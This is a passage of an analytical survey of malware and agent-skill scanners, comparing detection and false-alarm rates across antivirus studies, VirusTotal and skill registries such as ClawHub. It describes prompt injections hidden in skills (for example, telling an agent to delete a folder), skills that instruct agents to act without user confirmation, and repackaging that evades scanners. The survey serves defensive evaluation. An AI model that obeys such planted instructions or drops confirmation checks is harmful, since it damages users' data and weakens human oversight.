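Researchers often use VirusTotal's verdicts to decide which training samples are malicious, so such errors can end up in new classifiers. Vitale, Caballero and colleagues point out that many studies of malware classifiers report almost perfect performance, but the studies label their samples in different ways and even disagree about what a malware family is.

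### What scanners missed outside the laboratory

A *zero-day attack* exploits a software flaw before the flaw becomes public. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how long such attacks last. They worked at the antivirus company Symantec and used its records of programs downloaded on 11 million customers' computers. They took malware files that Symantec had linked to known flaws and checked when each file first appeared in the records. A file that appeared before the flaw became public was evidence of a zero-day attack.

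"Before We Knew It" found 18 flaws that attackers exploited between 2008 and 2011, before the flaws became public. Nobody had previously reported such attacks on 11 of them. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before the flaw became public, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. Most reached only a few computers. After publication, the number of attacks using a flaw grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

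These figures cannot give a detection rate, because the method finds only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. But the figures help to explain the laboratory results. A test set of widespread malware will contain very few of the attacks that stayed hidden for months, because those were aimed at a handful of victims.

In *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections*, Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues (2013) used a design borrowed from medical trials to study malware infections during everyday computer use. They sold laptops cheaply to 50 people around a Montreal university, installed a Trend Micro antivirus product, and let them use the machines as they liked for four months, inspecting each laptop monthly with diagnostic tools.

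The product detected 95 different threats on 19 of the laptops. The inspections found 18 more on 10 laptops. Nine of these were adware (programs that show unwanted advertisements or redirect searches), seven were other unwanted software, one was definitely malware, and one was suspected malware. The definite malware was a fake antivirus program that kept closing other applications and asked for payment details, and the victim noticed it and telephoned the researchers.

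If all 18 count as misses, the product caught 95 of 113 threats, or 84%. If adware and unwanted software don't count, it caught 95 of 97, or about 98%. Both rates could be too high, since the inspections may also have missed something.

Several months after the study ended, the researchers rescanned the files they had kept, and the product still flagged none of them. So lack of time to write a signature is not a good explanation for why it missed the adware. Trend Micro may not have considered those programs bad enough to flag, although all the users with adware had installed it unknowingly. Part of the gap between laboratory and field results is therefore a disagreement about what a scanner should detect.

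Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues compare their result with a larger survey by the security company SurfRight. Over 55 days in late 2009, more than 107,000 people used SurfRight's scanning tool, which found infections on 32% of the computers with up-to-date antivirus and 46% of those without protection. People often try a second scanner because they suspect a problem, so both percentages are probably too high for the general population.

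### How both results can be true

Laboratory testers need many samples that they know to be malicious, so they tend to use malware that somebody has already found and analysed. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) describes a test that also included targeted attacks, but these used well-established techniques. A user is just as likely to notice an attack that nobody had seen before.

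The best laboratory figures also come from several defences working together. The product looks up the file's reputation on a server, scans the file, and watches what it does. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products in a series that uses malware from live web addresses, so a product can also succeed by blocking the address. A registry that scans an upload without running it has only some of these defences, so the 96.8% for online scanning is a fairer comparison than the 99.79%, though it applies only to malware at least four weeks old.

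Money may also influence testing. Laboratories earn much of their income from the vendors whose products they test, including fees for participation and for the use of award logos. This does not mean that anyone falsifies results, and a laboratory that published only flattering ones would lose its value to buyers. But vendors can affect what the public sees. In the March 2026 test, some vendors asked AV-Comparatives to include their basic or free product instead of the full security suite. Vendors also control much of the field data, as Symantec did in the zero-day study.

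### When many engines vote

People who use VirusTotal to classify files have to decide how many engines must flag a file before they count it as malicious. Zhu and colleagues found that 50 of 93 research papers that described their method used a threshold of one. To test this rule, they chose 14,423 Windows programs that were new to VirusTotal, about half of which had at least one flag on the first day. They had 65 engines rescan them all daily for more than a year.

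The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. More than half of these changes were brief reversals, in which an engine changed its verdict and then changed it back, usually the next day. Two thirds of all changes followed an engine update. In another 15%, the same engine version gave different verdicts on the same file on consecutive days, and the researchers could not explain why.

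| Flags needed to call a file malicious | Files whose overall verdict changed during the year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Requiring a second flag made the verdict far more stable. Of the files that no engine flagged on the first day, about four in five received at least one flag later, so a single flag is weak evidence. A stable verdict can still be wrong. In a separate test on 80 harmless programs that the researchers had obfuscated, about three quarters of the engines raised false alarms, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of the programs. On 156 harmless programs without obfuscation, the engines raised almost no false alarms, and any threshold from 2 to 15 flags worked well.

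Counting flags makes most sense if the engines reach their verdicts independently. If two independent engines each miss 10% of malware, both will miss the same sample only 1% of the time. A copy of the first engine would add nothing. Ilir Gashi and colleagues studied this in 2009 with 1,599 malware samples that decoy computers had collected over 178 days. They submitted the samples to 32 engines through VirusTotal and counted a sample as detected by a pair if either engine flagged it. Pairs of different engines detected considerably more malware than single engines did. However, such a pair also raises the false alarms of both engines.

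*An Analysis of Android Malware* also suggests that engines can complement each other. In its collection of 2.47 million malicious Android apps, no two engines both flagged more than 52% of the samples.

But many engines are not independent. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six, including BitDefender, GData and ESET, whose verdicts over the year were nearly identical for 98% of the files. In another group, the verdicts of Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines changed together. One known reason is that some products share an engine. Ten of the 20 products in the March 2026 laboratory test use one of three engines, made by Bitdefender, Avira and Avast.

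Some engines, such as F-Secure, AegisLab, Comodo and Arcabit, also often changed a verdict within a week of other engines making the same change. They may have been copying, but timing alone cannot prove it, because several companies could have received the same new information and reacted at different speeds.

A registry might give less weight to engines that usually agree with each other, but it would have to keep checking which ones do, because *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time (2022)* found that the relationships between engines are highly volatile.

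VirusTotal's results also differ from those of the products people buy. Zhu and colleagues compared the desktop versions of 36 engines with their versions on VirusTotal. On average, an engine's two versions disagreed on 25% of the samples in one of the disguised ransomware sets and 29% in the other. Most engines caught more malware on VirusTotal, but most desktop versions were more often right when they raised an alarm. Vendors have good reason to be cautious about false alarms that interrupt paying customers.

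### Scanning a package registry

Package registry administrators have an even stronger reason. Programmers share Python code through the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish, much as anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub. For *Bad Snakes* (2023), Duc-Ly Vu, Zachary Newman and John Speed Meyers interviewed PyPI's administrators and tested three scanners that could check its packages for malware.

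The administrators would have to scan so many releases that they considered even one false alarm per thousand harmless packages too many. The three scanners raised false alarms on between 15% and 97% of harmless packages. The researchers could make the scanners' rules flag fewer packages, but the scanners then missed so much malware that they were useless.

The registry nevertheless removed a lot of malware. Outside security researchers ran their own scanners on new packages, sorted through the alarms, and reported the ones that looked real. The administrators then had to handle only a short list of checked reports. A scanner with many false alarms can therefore still be useful if someone is willing to sort through them, as companies that sell security products often are.

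The numbers would be similar for ClawHub, which gained roughly 350 skills a day between March and June 2026, not counting new versions of old ones. If nearly all of them are harmless, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about one wrong flag every three days, and a rate of 5% would produce about 17 a day. Semia, the scanner that translates skills into facts, flagged 22.5% of the clean skills in its test, a rate that would produce nearly 80 wrong flags a day.

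ClawHub can tolerate more false alarms than the Python administrators because its "suspicious" verdict only attaches a warning, so nobody has to investigate every case immediately. But users may stop reading the warnings if more than a third of all skills carry one.

### What carries over to skills

The results on changing verdicts largely apply to skills too. A clean result reflects what the scanner could detect on the day of the scan, so a registry should rescan old skills whenever it updates its scanners. Repeated scans also help with scanners based on language models, which can give different verdicts on the same text, as one did with the clawnads wallet.

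ClawScan's agreement with the other skill scanners is not independent confirmation, because it receives their results first. Two scanners built on the same language model could also share blind spots, as two antivirus products with the same engine do.

The packing experiments suggest that features common in both malicious and honest extensions can mislead a scanner. Few skills have anything to pack, but many honest ones read credentials or run shell commands. A scanner trained on malicious skills that do these things and harmless skills that don't would learn to flag the abilities themselves, much as the antivirus classifiers learned to flag packing. It could score very well on tests that left out honest skills with these abilities, then wrongly flag such skills in use.

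Some skills also closely resemble the adware on the Montreal laptops. One openly promotes ways around CAPTCHAs, and the dispute over skills like it is about what to forbid.

The high detection rates are much less likely to carry over to skills. Antivirus engines do best on files that resemble earlier malware, and most malicious skills contain only instructions in ordinary language. Anyone can reword those instructions, whereas Moser and colleagues had to build a special tool to rewrite a worm without breaking it.

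In the 2026 laboratory test, antivirus products stopped most of the malware that scanning had missed once the malware ran. A registry can't assume that running skills would help as much, because a worm's own code determines what it does, while what an agent does with a skill's instructions also depends on the model, the task and the tools available.

Antivirus vendors also receive reports from the computers they protect. Symantec used these reports to trace files across 11 million machines. A registry can count a skill's installs, but its operators will usually find out what the skill did on users' computers only if somebody tells them.

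## Controlled tests of skill scanners

Tests on skills with known labels can measure how many bad skills a scanner misses, which a registry's own records can't show. Researchers often know the labels because they planted the harmful parts themselves. Sensitivity, the share of bad skills that a scanner flags, ranges from 0% to 98% in these tests, depending on the scanner and the skills.

### How SkillsMetric scores a skill

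In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a rule-based scanner and tested it on 2,000 skills from a public collection, which they treated as benign, and 266 malicious skills they made. They created 199 of these by inserting attacks into real skills, wrote 50 from scratch, and added 17 to cover particular attacks such as social engineering.

The scanner reads SKILL.md and any scripts in five stages, each of which can add points to a risk score:

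| Stage | What it looks for | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern density | Keywords and functions such as `exec`, `curl` and paths to credential files | 15 |
| Statistical anomaly | Text that looks encoded or encrypted | 20 |
| Dataflow taint | Sensitive data that a script reads, transforms and sends | 30 |
| Import anomaly | Unusual combinations of libraries | 15 |
| Capability mismatch | Network or file access that the skill does not declare | 10 |

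A skill gets 5 extra points if two stages find something and 10 if three do, not counting the statistical stage. The scanner flags every skill that reaches 25 points.

The scores separate malicious from benign skills well. A randomly chosen malicious skill scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one about 93% of the time (an *AUC* of 0.93). But the scanner flagged only 166 of the 266 malicious skills, a sensitivity of 62%. Chen and colleagues had set the threshold high so that the scanner would flag few ordinary skills. When they scanned the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills, 95% scored below 17 and only 1.75% reached 25.

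The scanner also flagged about 96 of the 2,000 benign skills, so its specificity was about 95% and its precision 63%. Precision would be much lower in a registry, where malicious skills are rarer than the 12% in the test set. If 1% of skills were malicious, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

### Why it catches theft and misses deletion

Chen and colleagues report results for sixteen kinds of attack, including these:

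| Attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Sending the user's data to an outsider | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Hiding a payload inside other content | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Running an undisguised dangerous command | 24 of 29 (83%) |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Downloading and running a remote script | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| Destroying files | 0 of 11 (0%) |

A script that steals data has to read something sensitive and send it somewhere. If it also encodes the data before sending it, the taint stage detects the whole chain and adds 30 points, which is enough to flag the script. Such a script usually also names a credentials file and imports a network library, so other stages add to the score.

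No other stage can reach 25 points alone, so an attack that leaves only one kind of trace will always pass unless that trace is a data flow.

*Prompt injection* here means an instruction in SKILL.md that is falsely presented as the user's wishes, such as a note that the project is obsolete and the agent should delete its folder. The five stages mostly look for code and encoded data, and a sentence like this contains neither. The five prompt injections that the scanner caught all included blocks of code. The 42% detection rate therefore reflects how often the attack came with code, and is little evidence of how well the scanner handles instructions in plain English.

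The file-destroying skills used standard Python functions, such as `shutil.rmtree`, which deletes a folder and its contents. They sent no data, encoded nothing and imported no unusual libraries. The pattern stage could have looked for deletion commands, but Chen and colleagues thought these were too common in harmless skills. Remote scripts probably scored low for a different reason: most of the harmful code was not in the bundle.

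Some of these categories are very small. A scanner that catches a quarter of all file-destroying skills would miss all eleven about 4% of the time. The scanner's design is better evidence of a weakness with these skills than the counts are, since it has no stage that would respond to an ordinary deletion. For prompt injection, five out of twelve is compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 72%.

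### Is 0% a theorem?

Chen and colleagues call file destruction and prompt injection "fundamental blind spots" of static analysis. I think that's too strong for file destruction if "fundamental" means that no static scanner could do better, so the two cases should be considered separately.

Rice's theorem applies to procedures that must be right for every program, and the deletion is visible in the code of these eleven skills. A rule that flagged every call to `shutil.rmtree` would catch any skill that uses it.

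Such a rule would also flag benign skills, though perhaps not many. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched the instruction files of 1.53 million English-language skills and found destructive commands in 2.0% of them. SkillsMetric already flags 4.8% of benign skills. Sanko and Tian did not search bundled scripts, where deletion may be more common.

A match shows only that the skill deletes something. Q5 is whether the skill does what its description says, and answering it can rule out some deletions. If the invoice script deleted the user's `Projects` folder, a reviewer could reject it without knowing anything about the user, because the script doesn't need to touch that folder to make an expense sheet. SkillsMetric's capability stage is the only one that addresses Q5, and Chen and colleagues limited it to 10 points because honest authors declare capabilities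 so inconsistently. As a result, SkillsMetric can't flag a skill for failing Q5 alone, even when it plainly does.

Better engineering could therefore fix most of the 0% result. The hard cases are skills that are supposed to delete things. A skill described as "removes old projects" passes Q5 when it deletes a folder, but that leaves Q4, whether the user still wants that folder. The bundle doesn't contain that answer, so a better scanner would not find it, but the agent could ask the user.

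*SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on pairs of near-identical skills, in which the harmless version checks free disk space and the malicious version deletes files. The paper's own classifier, a small language model trained on labelled skills, flagged all 90 harmless and all 90 malicious versions, apparently because the template was unlike anything in its training data. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless versions. A scanner that never flagged anything would do equally well on the harmless versions, so this result doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 recognised the deletions. But a scanner can find the difference between the versions because it is in the text.

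### Rules and language models as readers

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine skill scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The scanners from Cisco and Sentry can run with or without a language model, so comparing their results in the two modes shows what the model adds. The last column below applies each scanner's error rates to a registry where 1% of skills are malicious.

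| Scanner | Sensitivity | Benign skills flagged | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| Cisco, with a model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 2.5% |
| Sentry, rules only | 28.7% | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry, with a model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 4.1% |
| Tencent's A.I.G, model-based | 86.6% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 69% |

Adding a model roughly tripled sensitivity but caused more false alarms. The model helped most with attacks written in English. Cisco's rules caught 19% of prompt injections, while Cisco's model-based mode caught 83% and Sentry's caught 98%. Static review can therefore find many of the attacks that SkillsMetric missed.

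Rule-based scanners can also reach high sensitivity if they flag enough skills. One of them, SkillScan-Security, caught 84% of the malicious skills but also flagged 64% of the benign ones.

Two features of the test may make some scanners look better than they are. The benign skills were popular ones that had passed ClawHub's screening, which has included VirusTotal, so VirusTotal's very low false alarm rate may partly result from that selection. Guo and colleagues had a language model write 3,214 of the malicious skills, and kept those whose harmful behaviour appeared when an agent ran them. They kept a prompt injection even if the agent noticed it and refused, so some of these attacks may have been unusually easy to notice.

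False alarm rates also depend heavily on the benign skills. Cisco's scanner, used with a model, flagged 37% of the benign skills here. *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 23% in a test with 100 real malicious skills and 100 popular benign ones, and *SkillSentry* (2026) reports 54% on a third set. The scanner caught between 93% and 97% of the malicious skills in all three tests. Part of the variation in false alarms may come from the model, since Guo's and Wang's teams connected the scanner to different models.

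A reader has to judge whether a skill's stated job explains actions such as installing software or requesting access tokens. Guo and colleagues paired scanners made for software packages, which suit a skill's code, with filters made for prompt injection, which suit its instructions. When a flag from either tool was enough, the pairs that caught nearly all malicious skills also flagged most benign ones. When both tools had to flag a skill, the pairs that raised no false alarms caught at most 5% of the malicious skills. Separate verdicts on the code and the instructions evidently can't replace comparing the two, which Q5 requires.

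### A model with a checklist

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) presents SkillAudit, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a whole skill and reports which of 21 risk patterns it contains. To validate this step, the researchers inserted problems into 29 skills, and experts labelled 186 findings. The model found 169 of them (91%) and reported another 50 that the experts had not labelled, so its precision was 77%.

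In the SkillAudit test, the model found 55 of the 56 findings in the prompt-injection group. That rate is much higher than SkillsMetric's five out of twelve, but the two aren't directly comparable because the SkillAudit test counts individual findings and SkillsMetric counts whole skills. The SkillAudit experts also used the same 21 patterns as the model, so the test could not reveal problems missing from that list. The test also gives little evidence of how often the model would wrongly flag a clean skill, because the skills averaged more than six findings each.

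Fifty of the 186 findings are code-quality problems unrelated to attacks, such as a missing limit on how long a script waits for a website. The model did worse on some of these, finding seven of twelve cases where a script failed to clean up after itself.

The model also missed three of the sixteen libraries that had no pinned version, which a simple text check can find. A registry would therefore do better to use rules for such checks and the model for questions about meaning.

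### Instructions not to ask the user

Sanko and Tian studied instructions that reduce human control over an agent, such as "push without confirmation". They call these instructions *oversight-loosening* and estimate that about one in seventeen skills contains one. Most are there for convenience and show no sign of bad intent, but they remove a check that could stop a mistake or an attack.

Scanners were tested on 400 lines from skills, 61 of which loosened oversight. Other lines tightened it, for example by telling the agent never to push without confirmation. A scanner got credit for a line only if it reported a problem of at least medium severity there.

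| Reader | Sensitivity | Precision | Share of flags on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 2% | 14% | 29% |
| Cisco, with GPT-5.4 | 15% | 39% | 13% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| SkillSpector, with GPT-5.4 | 46% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 with the researchers' definitions | 61% | 71% | 4% |

In three of the four scanner configurations, between 23% and 29% of the flags were for instructions that protect the user. For example, one of SkillSpector's rules flags "do not auto-approve" as well as instructions to approve automatically. Adding such a safeguard may therefore make a skill look more dangerous. The figure for Cisco's rules is weak evidence because it seems to rest on only two of seven flags.

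Sanko and Tian conclude that these scanners are limited by the question the model is asked rather than by the model's ability. GPT-5.4 did much better when they gave it their definitions than when it worked inside either scanner, and its ability can't explain the difference because the model was the same.

More than the wording of the question changed, however. When given the researchers' definitions, GPT-5.4 had to classify one line at a time, with only the heading and neighbouring lines as context. The scanners examined whole skills and selected what to report. Some of the improvement may come from making the model assess each line. The scanners were also looking for security problems, so they can be right to pass a convenient instruction that is not malicious.

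The model matters too. Sanko and Tian gave the same definitions to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and its F1 score for loosening instructions was 0.56, compared with 0.65 for GPT-5.4. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 scored 0.34, so changing the task made a bigger difference than changing the model, though the two models are from the same family.

Huang and colleagues compared a wider range. They gave four models the same prompt, which explained how malicious behaviour differs from authorised security work, and tested them on 1,500 malicious and 447 benign skills:

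| Reader | Sensitivity | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight labelled examples | 87.9% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.1% | 28.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 2.5% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 10.5% | 0.7% |

Grok 4.3 flagged forty times as many benign skills as GPT-5.5 when given the same question. Wang, He and colleagues tried different models in their own detector, and its F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.93, although they may have tuned the detector for the model that did best. Adding eight examples to the prompt also improved GPT-5.5 considerably, while extra reasoning did not. A registry that wants a better scanner should therefore test changes to both the prompt and the model.

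### Unfamiliar skills and attackers who adapt

A scanner can do well in a test by learning the habits of the people who built the test. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 9,740 skills from eleven sources and trained simple classifiers on the words in them. When the training and test skills came from the same sources, the best classifier wrongly flagged 9% of the benign skills. When the test skills came from sources it had not seen, it wrongly flagged 62% of the benign skills. It still caught 96% of the malicious ones, so its main problem was false alarms on unfamiliar benign skills.

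Three existing scanners missed most of the malicious skills from unseen sources. SkillSpector's rules caught none of the 839 malicious skills and Cisco's caught 2.5%, though both rarely flagged benign ones. SkillFortify caught 25% but also flagged half of the benign skills. SkillFortify and the sound analysis in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* have the same author. The guarantee of a sound analysis does not cover attacks that its rule leaves out.

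Testing scanners only on real attacks would not solve the problem, because the known ones are so alike. Of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 609 delivered malware and two accounts had published 569. VirusTotal caught 88% of these 703 skills but 22% of the full set, which includes many more attacks written in English. Tencent's A.I.G caught 74% of the real skills and 87% of the full set, so it ranks below VirusTotal on the real skills but above it on the full set.

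Both kinds of test set are fixed, but an attacker can adapt to the scanner. Several scanners are open source, so an attacker can run them privately and revise a skill until it passes. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) repackaged 1,613 known malicious skills, and each of the eight scanners they tested missed more than 90% of the repackaged copies.

Failures in a constructed test therefore carry over to real use better than successes do. An attacker who wants to delete files doesn't have to disguise anything to get past SkillsMetric, because its rules don't flag ordinary deletions. Its 93% for data theft applies to attackers who did not adapt to it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed skills lack the disguises a determined attacker would use. They also inserted most of their attacks into skills written for other purposes, which should make a mismatch with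 the description easier to notice. A careful attacker would build the skill around a purpose that explains the access the attack needs, such as a backup skill that reads and uploads every file.

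## Scanners at work in public registries

Nobody knows which skills in a public registry are malicious, so researchers cannot measure a scanner's error rates there directly. They have instead counted how many skills each scanner flags, compared scanners with each other, and checked some verdicts by hand.

### How many skills scanners flag

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces in March 2026 for *Context Matters* (2026). For two of the marketplaces, ClawHub and Skills.sh, they compared the published scan results with those from two scanners they ran themselves, one from Cisco and the other a prompt to GPT-5.3. The table gives the share of scanned skills that each scanner flagged.

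| Scanner | ClawHub | Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | 41.9% | |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | |
| Agent Trust Hub | | 13.8% |
| Snyk | | 7.7% |
| Socket | | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 prompt | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |

ClawHub looks far more dangerous than Skills.sh in the published results, mostly because of the choice of scanner. Cisco's scanner, which ran on both registries, flagged nearly the same share of each.

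The share of skills flagged also depends on the date. At the end of May, VirusTotal flagged only 8% of the ClawHub skills for which it had a result, according to data from Koc and colleagues. The registry's contents had changed by then, and the way VirusTotal or ClawHub arrived at a "suspicious" result may have changed too.

On Skills.sh, 19% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 46% of repositories contained such a skill because many repositories hold several.

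Flag rates have stayed high. For *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) downloaded 85,130 ClawHub skills along with their audit reports. The scanner SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills it had analysed and found at least a minor problem in 91.4%.

### How little the flags overlap

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners skill by skill on 67,453 ClawHub skills. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 of them, VirusTotal 5,225, and ClawHub's static rules 4,434.

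| Which scanners flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.3% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.7% |
| Static rules only | 805 | 1.2% |
| Two of the three | 5,979 | 8.9% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

Of the 35,600 skills with any flag, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry that relied on a single scanner would miss everything that scanner misses.

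The scanners disagree partly because they flag skills at very different rates. SkillSpector flagged about half the registry and the other two flagged less than 8% each, so most of the skills SkillSpector flagged could not have been flagged by another scanner. At most 6.6% of skills could have been flagged by all three. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static rules flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so these two scanners agree more than the headline figures suggest.

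VirusTotal and the static rules are a better test because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They had only 586 flagged skills in common, and two unrelated scanners with the same flag rates would share about 343 by chance.

Different scanners on another marketplace gave a similar result. Holzbauer and colleagues found 27,111 skills on Skills.sh that five scanners had all examined. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by exactly one, and 33 by all five.

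### Why ClawScan's verdicts are not ground truth

When scanners disagree, the registry's final verdict may not be a reliable way to decide which was right. The next table shows how often each scanner flagged skills in each of ClawScan's three categories.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static rules | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
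| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills and hardly any of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal did the opposite. Koc and colleagues attribute this to where the evidence is, since antivirus engines look for malware in bundled files, whereas SkillSpector checks what the instructions ask for and whether the author has disclosed it. Oddly, SkillSpector still flagged clean skills almost five times as often as malicious ones. The researchers counted failed or missing scans as "not flagged", which may partly explain this result.

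The table does not show how accurate the scanners are, because GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts with the scanners' results in its input. If ClawScan's verdicts tend to follow VirusTotal's results, VirusTotal will appear to be good at finding malicious skills, whether or not it is. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so it may make some of the same mistakes as ClawScan. ClawScan marked 87% of its verdicts as high confidence, but the model assigned those ratings to its own verdicts.

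Koc and colleagues acknowledge all this. They call the verdicts a "silver standard", meaning possibly useful automatic labels that no person has confirmed, and suggest adding human labels later. They measure only how often the scanners disagree, which does not require knowing which one is right. As with VirusTotal's verdicts, a scanner trained on these labels would learn their mistakes too.

### What two human reviewers found

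Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. They needed skills whose exact files they could still read, so they looked for ones whose current version matched a 20 March archive file by file. Only 276 skills qualified, and at least one scanner had flagged 122 of them.

The sample included 180 of the 276 skills, 100 of which no scanner had flagged. Two annotators, with seven and five years' experience, labelled every skill independently without seeing the scan results, then discussed the cases where they disagreed.

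The annotators judged whether there was a definite reason for a person to review each skill, such as a risk to privacy or money. Access to something sensitive was not enough on its own. They judged that 69 of the 180 skills deserved review. "Deserves review" is still much broader than "malicious", since an honest author can write a skill that makes payments without asking.

Xiong and Zhang estimated rates for the whole pool by giving each skill a weight equal to the number of skills it represented. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

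| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based scanner | 61% (53–70) | 81% (76–87) | 67% (56–78) |
| Static rules | 22% (17–27) | 95% (92–99) | 75% (57–92) |
| VirusTotal | 25% (19–31) | 85% (81–88) | 51% (39–63) |

After weighting, 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged still deserved review, which does not mean that all of these were malicious. Most of the skills VirusTotal missed probably contained no malware, so its 25% is not its detection rate for malware.

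These figures imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved review. The model-based scanner alone flagged about 65 of these, and all three scanners together flagged about 70. The other two scanners therefore added only about five, even though their flags seldom overlapped. Many of their additional flags were on skills that the annotators considered acceptable.

The pool is less than half a percent of the registry and contains only skills that had not changed since March, so the rates may differ for newer skills. The rates also depend on how readily these two annotators would call for a review.

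### Disagreements about what to look for

Scanners disagree partly because reviewers have no agreed definition of "malicious". One scanner may look for known malware, another for careless handling of passwords, and a third for abilities the author has not disclosed. They can give the same skill different verdicts without any of them being wrong.

In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared both whether scanners flag a skill and what they report about it. They translated each scanner's categories into a common list of *mechanisms*, or ways an attack can work, such as running code or manipulating a dependency. They counted every mechanism that any scanner reported for a skill.

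When four scanners reviewed 386 marketplace skills, 79.9% of the mechanisms they reported appeared in only one scanner's report. The figure was 82.4% when a partly different set of three scanners reviewed 317 malicious skills. Nobody checked whether all the reported mechanisms were real, so these figures do not show how many real problems an extra scanner would find.

Some of the differences between scanners are only in how they label the same finding. A skill called metamask contained an instruction to download a script and run it immediately. Cisco's scanner classified this command as a supply-chain attack. Another scanner, Caterpillar, classified it as data exfiltration but described it as remote code execution. The common list recorded two mechanisms for this one command, so the figures of about 80% overstate how often scanners detected different things.

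Scanners also disagree about which problems are serious. One skill for sending voice messages passes an access token to a script as part of a command. Snyk's scanner rated this a serious risk and blocked the skill. SkillSpector passed the skill but flagged missing user warnings. Socket and Agent Trust Hub passed it without mentioning the token. A more capable language model would not necessarily settle this case, because the registry first has to decide whether to block honest skills that handle secrets carelessly.

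### Capability and intent

A registry can avoid some of this confusion by reporting two scores for each skill, as *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did for 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, SkillsMP. One score measured evidence of malicious intent, and the other measured *exposure*, which depends on what the skill can reach and on features that extend its effects, such as acting without supervision.

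| Verdict on intent | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

Of the skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict and 315 did not. A scanner that flags powerful skills will therefore flag mostly benign ones, while one that checks only for bad intent will pass many skills that could do serious damage if an outsider misled the agent.

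Koc and colleagues give examples of both kinds of judgement. A skill called Granola copies meeting notes to the user's computer through the user's logged-in session. ClawScan rated it clean because the skill discloses this, while SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100. A skill for controlling Roku televisions came from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but ClawScan rated it suspicious. The skill could also take commands through the messaging app Telegram, which it did not properly disclose, and it had no clear check on who could send them.

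Which marketplace looks worse can depend on the measure. Pandey and colleagues found significant exposure in 66% of the ClawHub skills and 39% of those from SkillsMP, but signs of malicious intent in 3.6% of the ClawHub skills and 6.6% of those from SkillsMP. They warn against using these figures to rank the marketplaces, because they sampled the two differently and the gap in malicious intent widened a lot when they added more ClawHub skills.

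Intent is also hard to judge from a skill's files. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which both professional testers and criminals use. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues inspected the real skills with the highest SkillsMetric scores, most were legitimate security tools.

The scanner in this study belongs to Metano Labs, where several authors work, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% received the same verdict. They also read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats. With a sample of that size, up to about 2.1% of the benign verdicts could still be wrong, or about 125 skills, compared with the 206 that the scanner rated malicious.

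A registry that wanted to act on exposure could start with skills that have dangerous combinations of capabilities. In this sample, 628 skills had access to private data, read content from untrusted sources, and could send data out. An attacker who controlled the untrusted content could try to make the agent send the private data. Pandey and colleagues consider this group small enough to review by hand.

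### Why honest skills set off alarms

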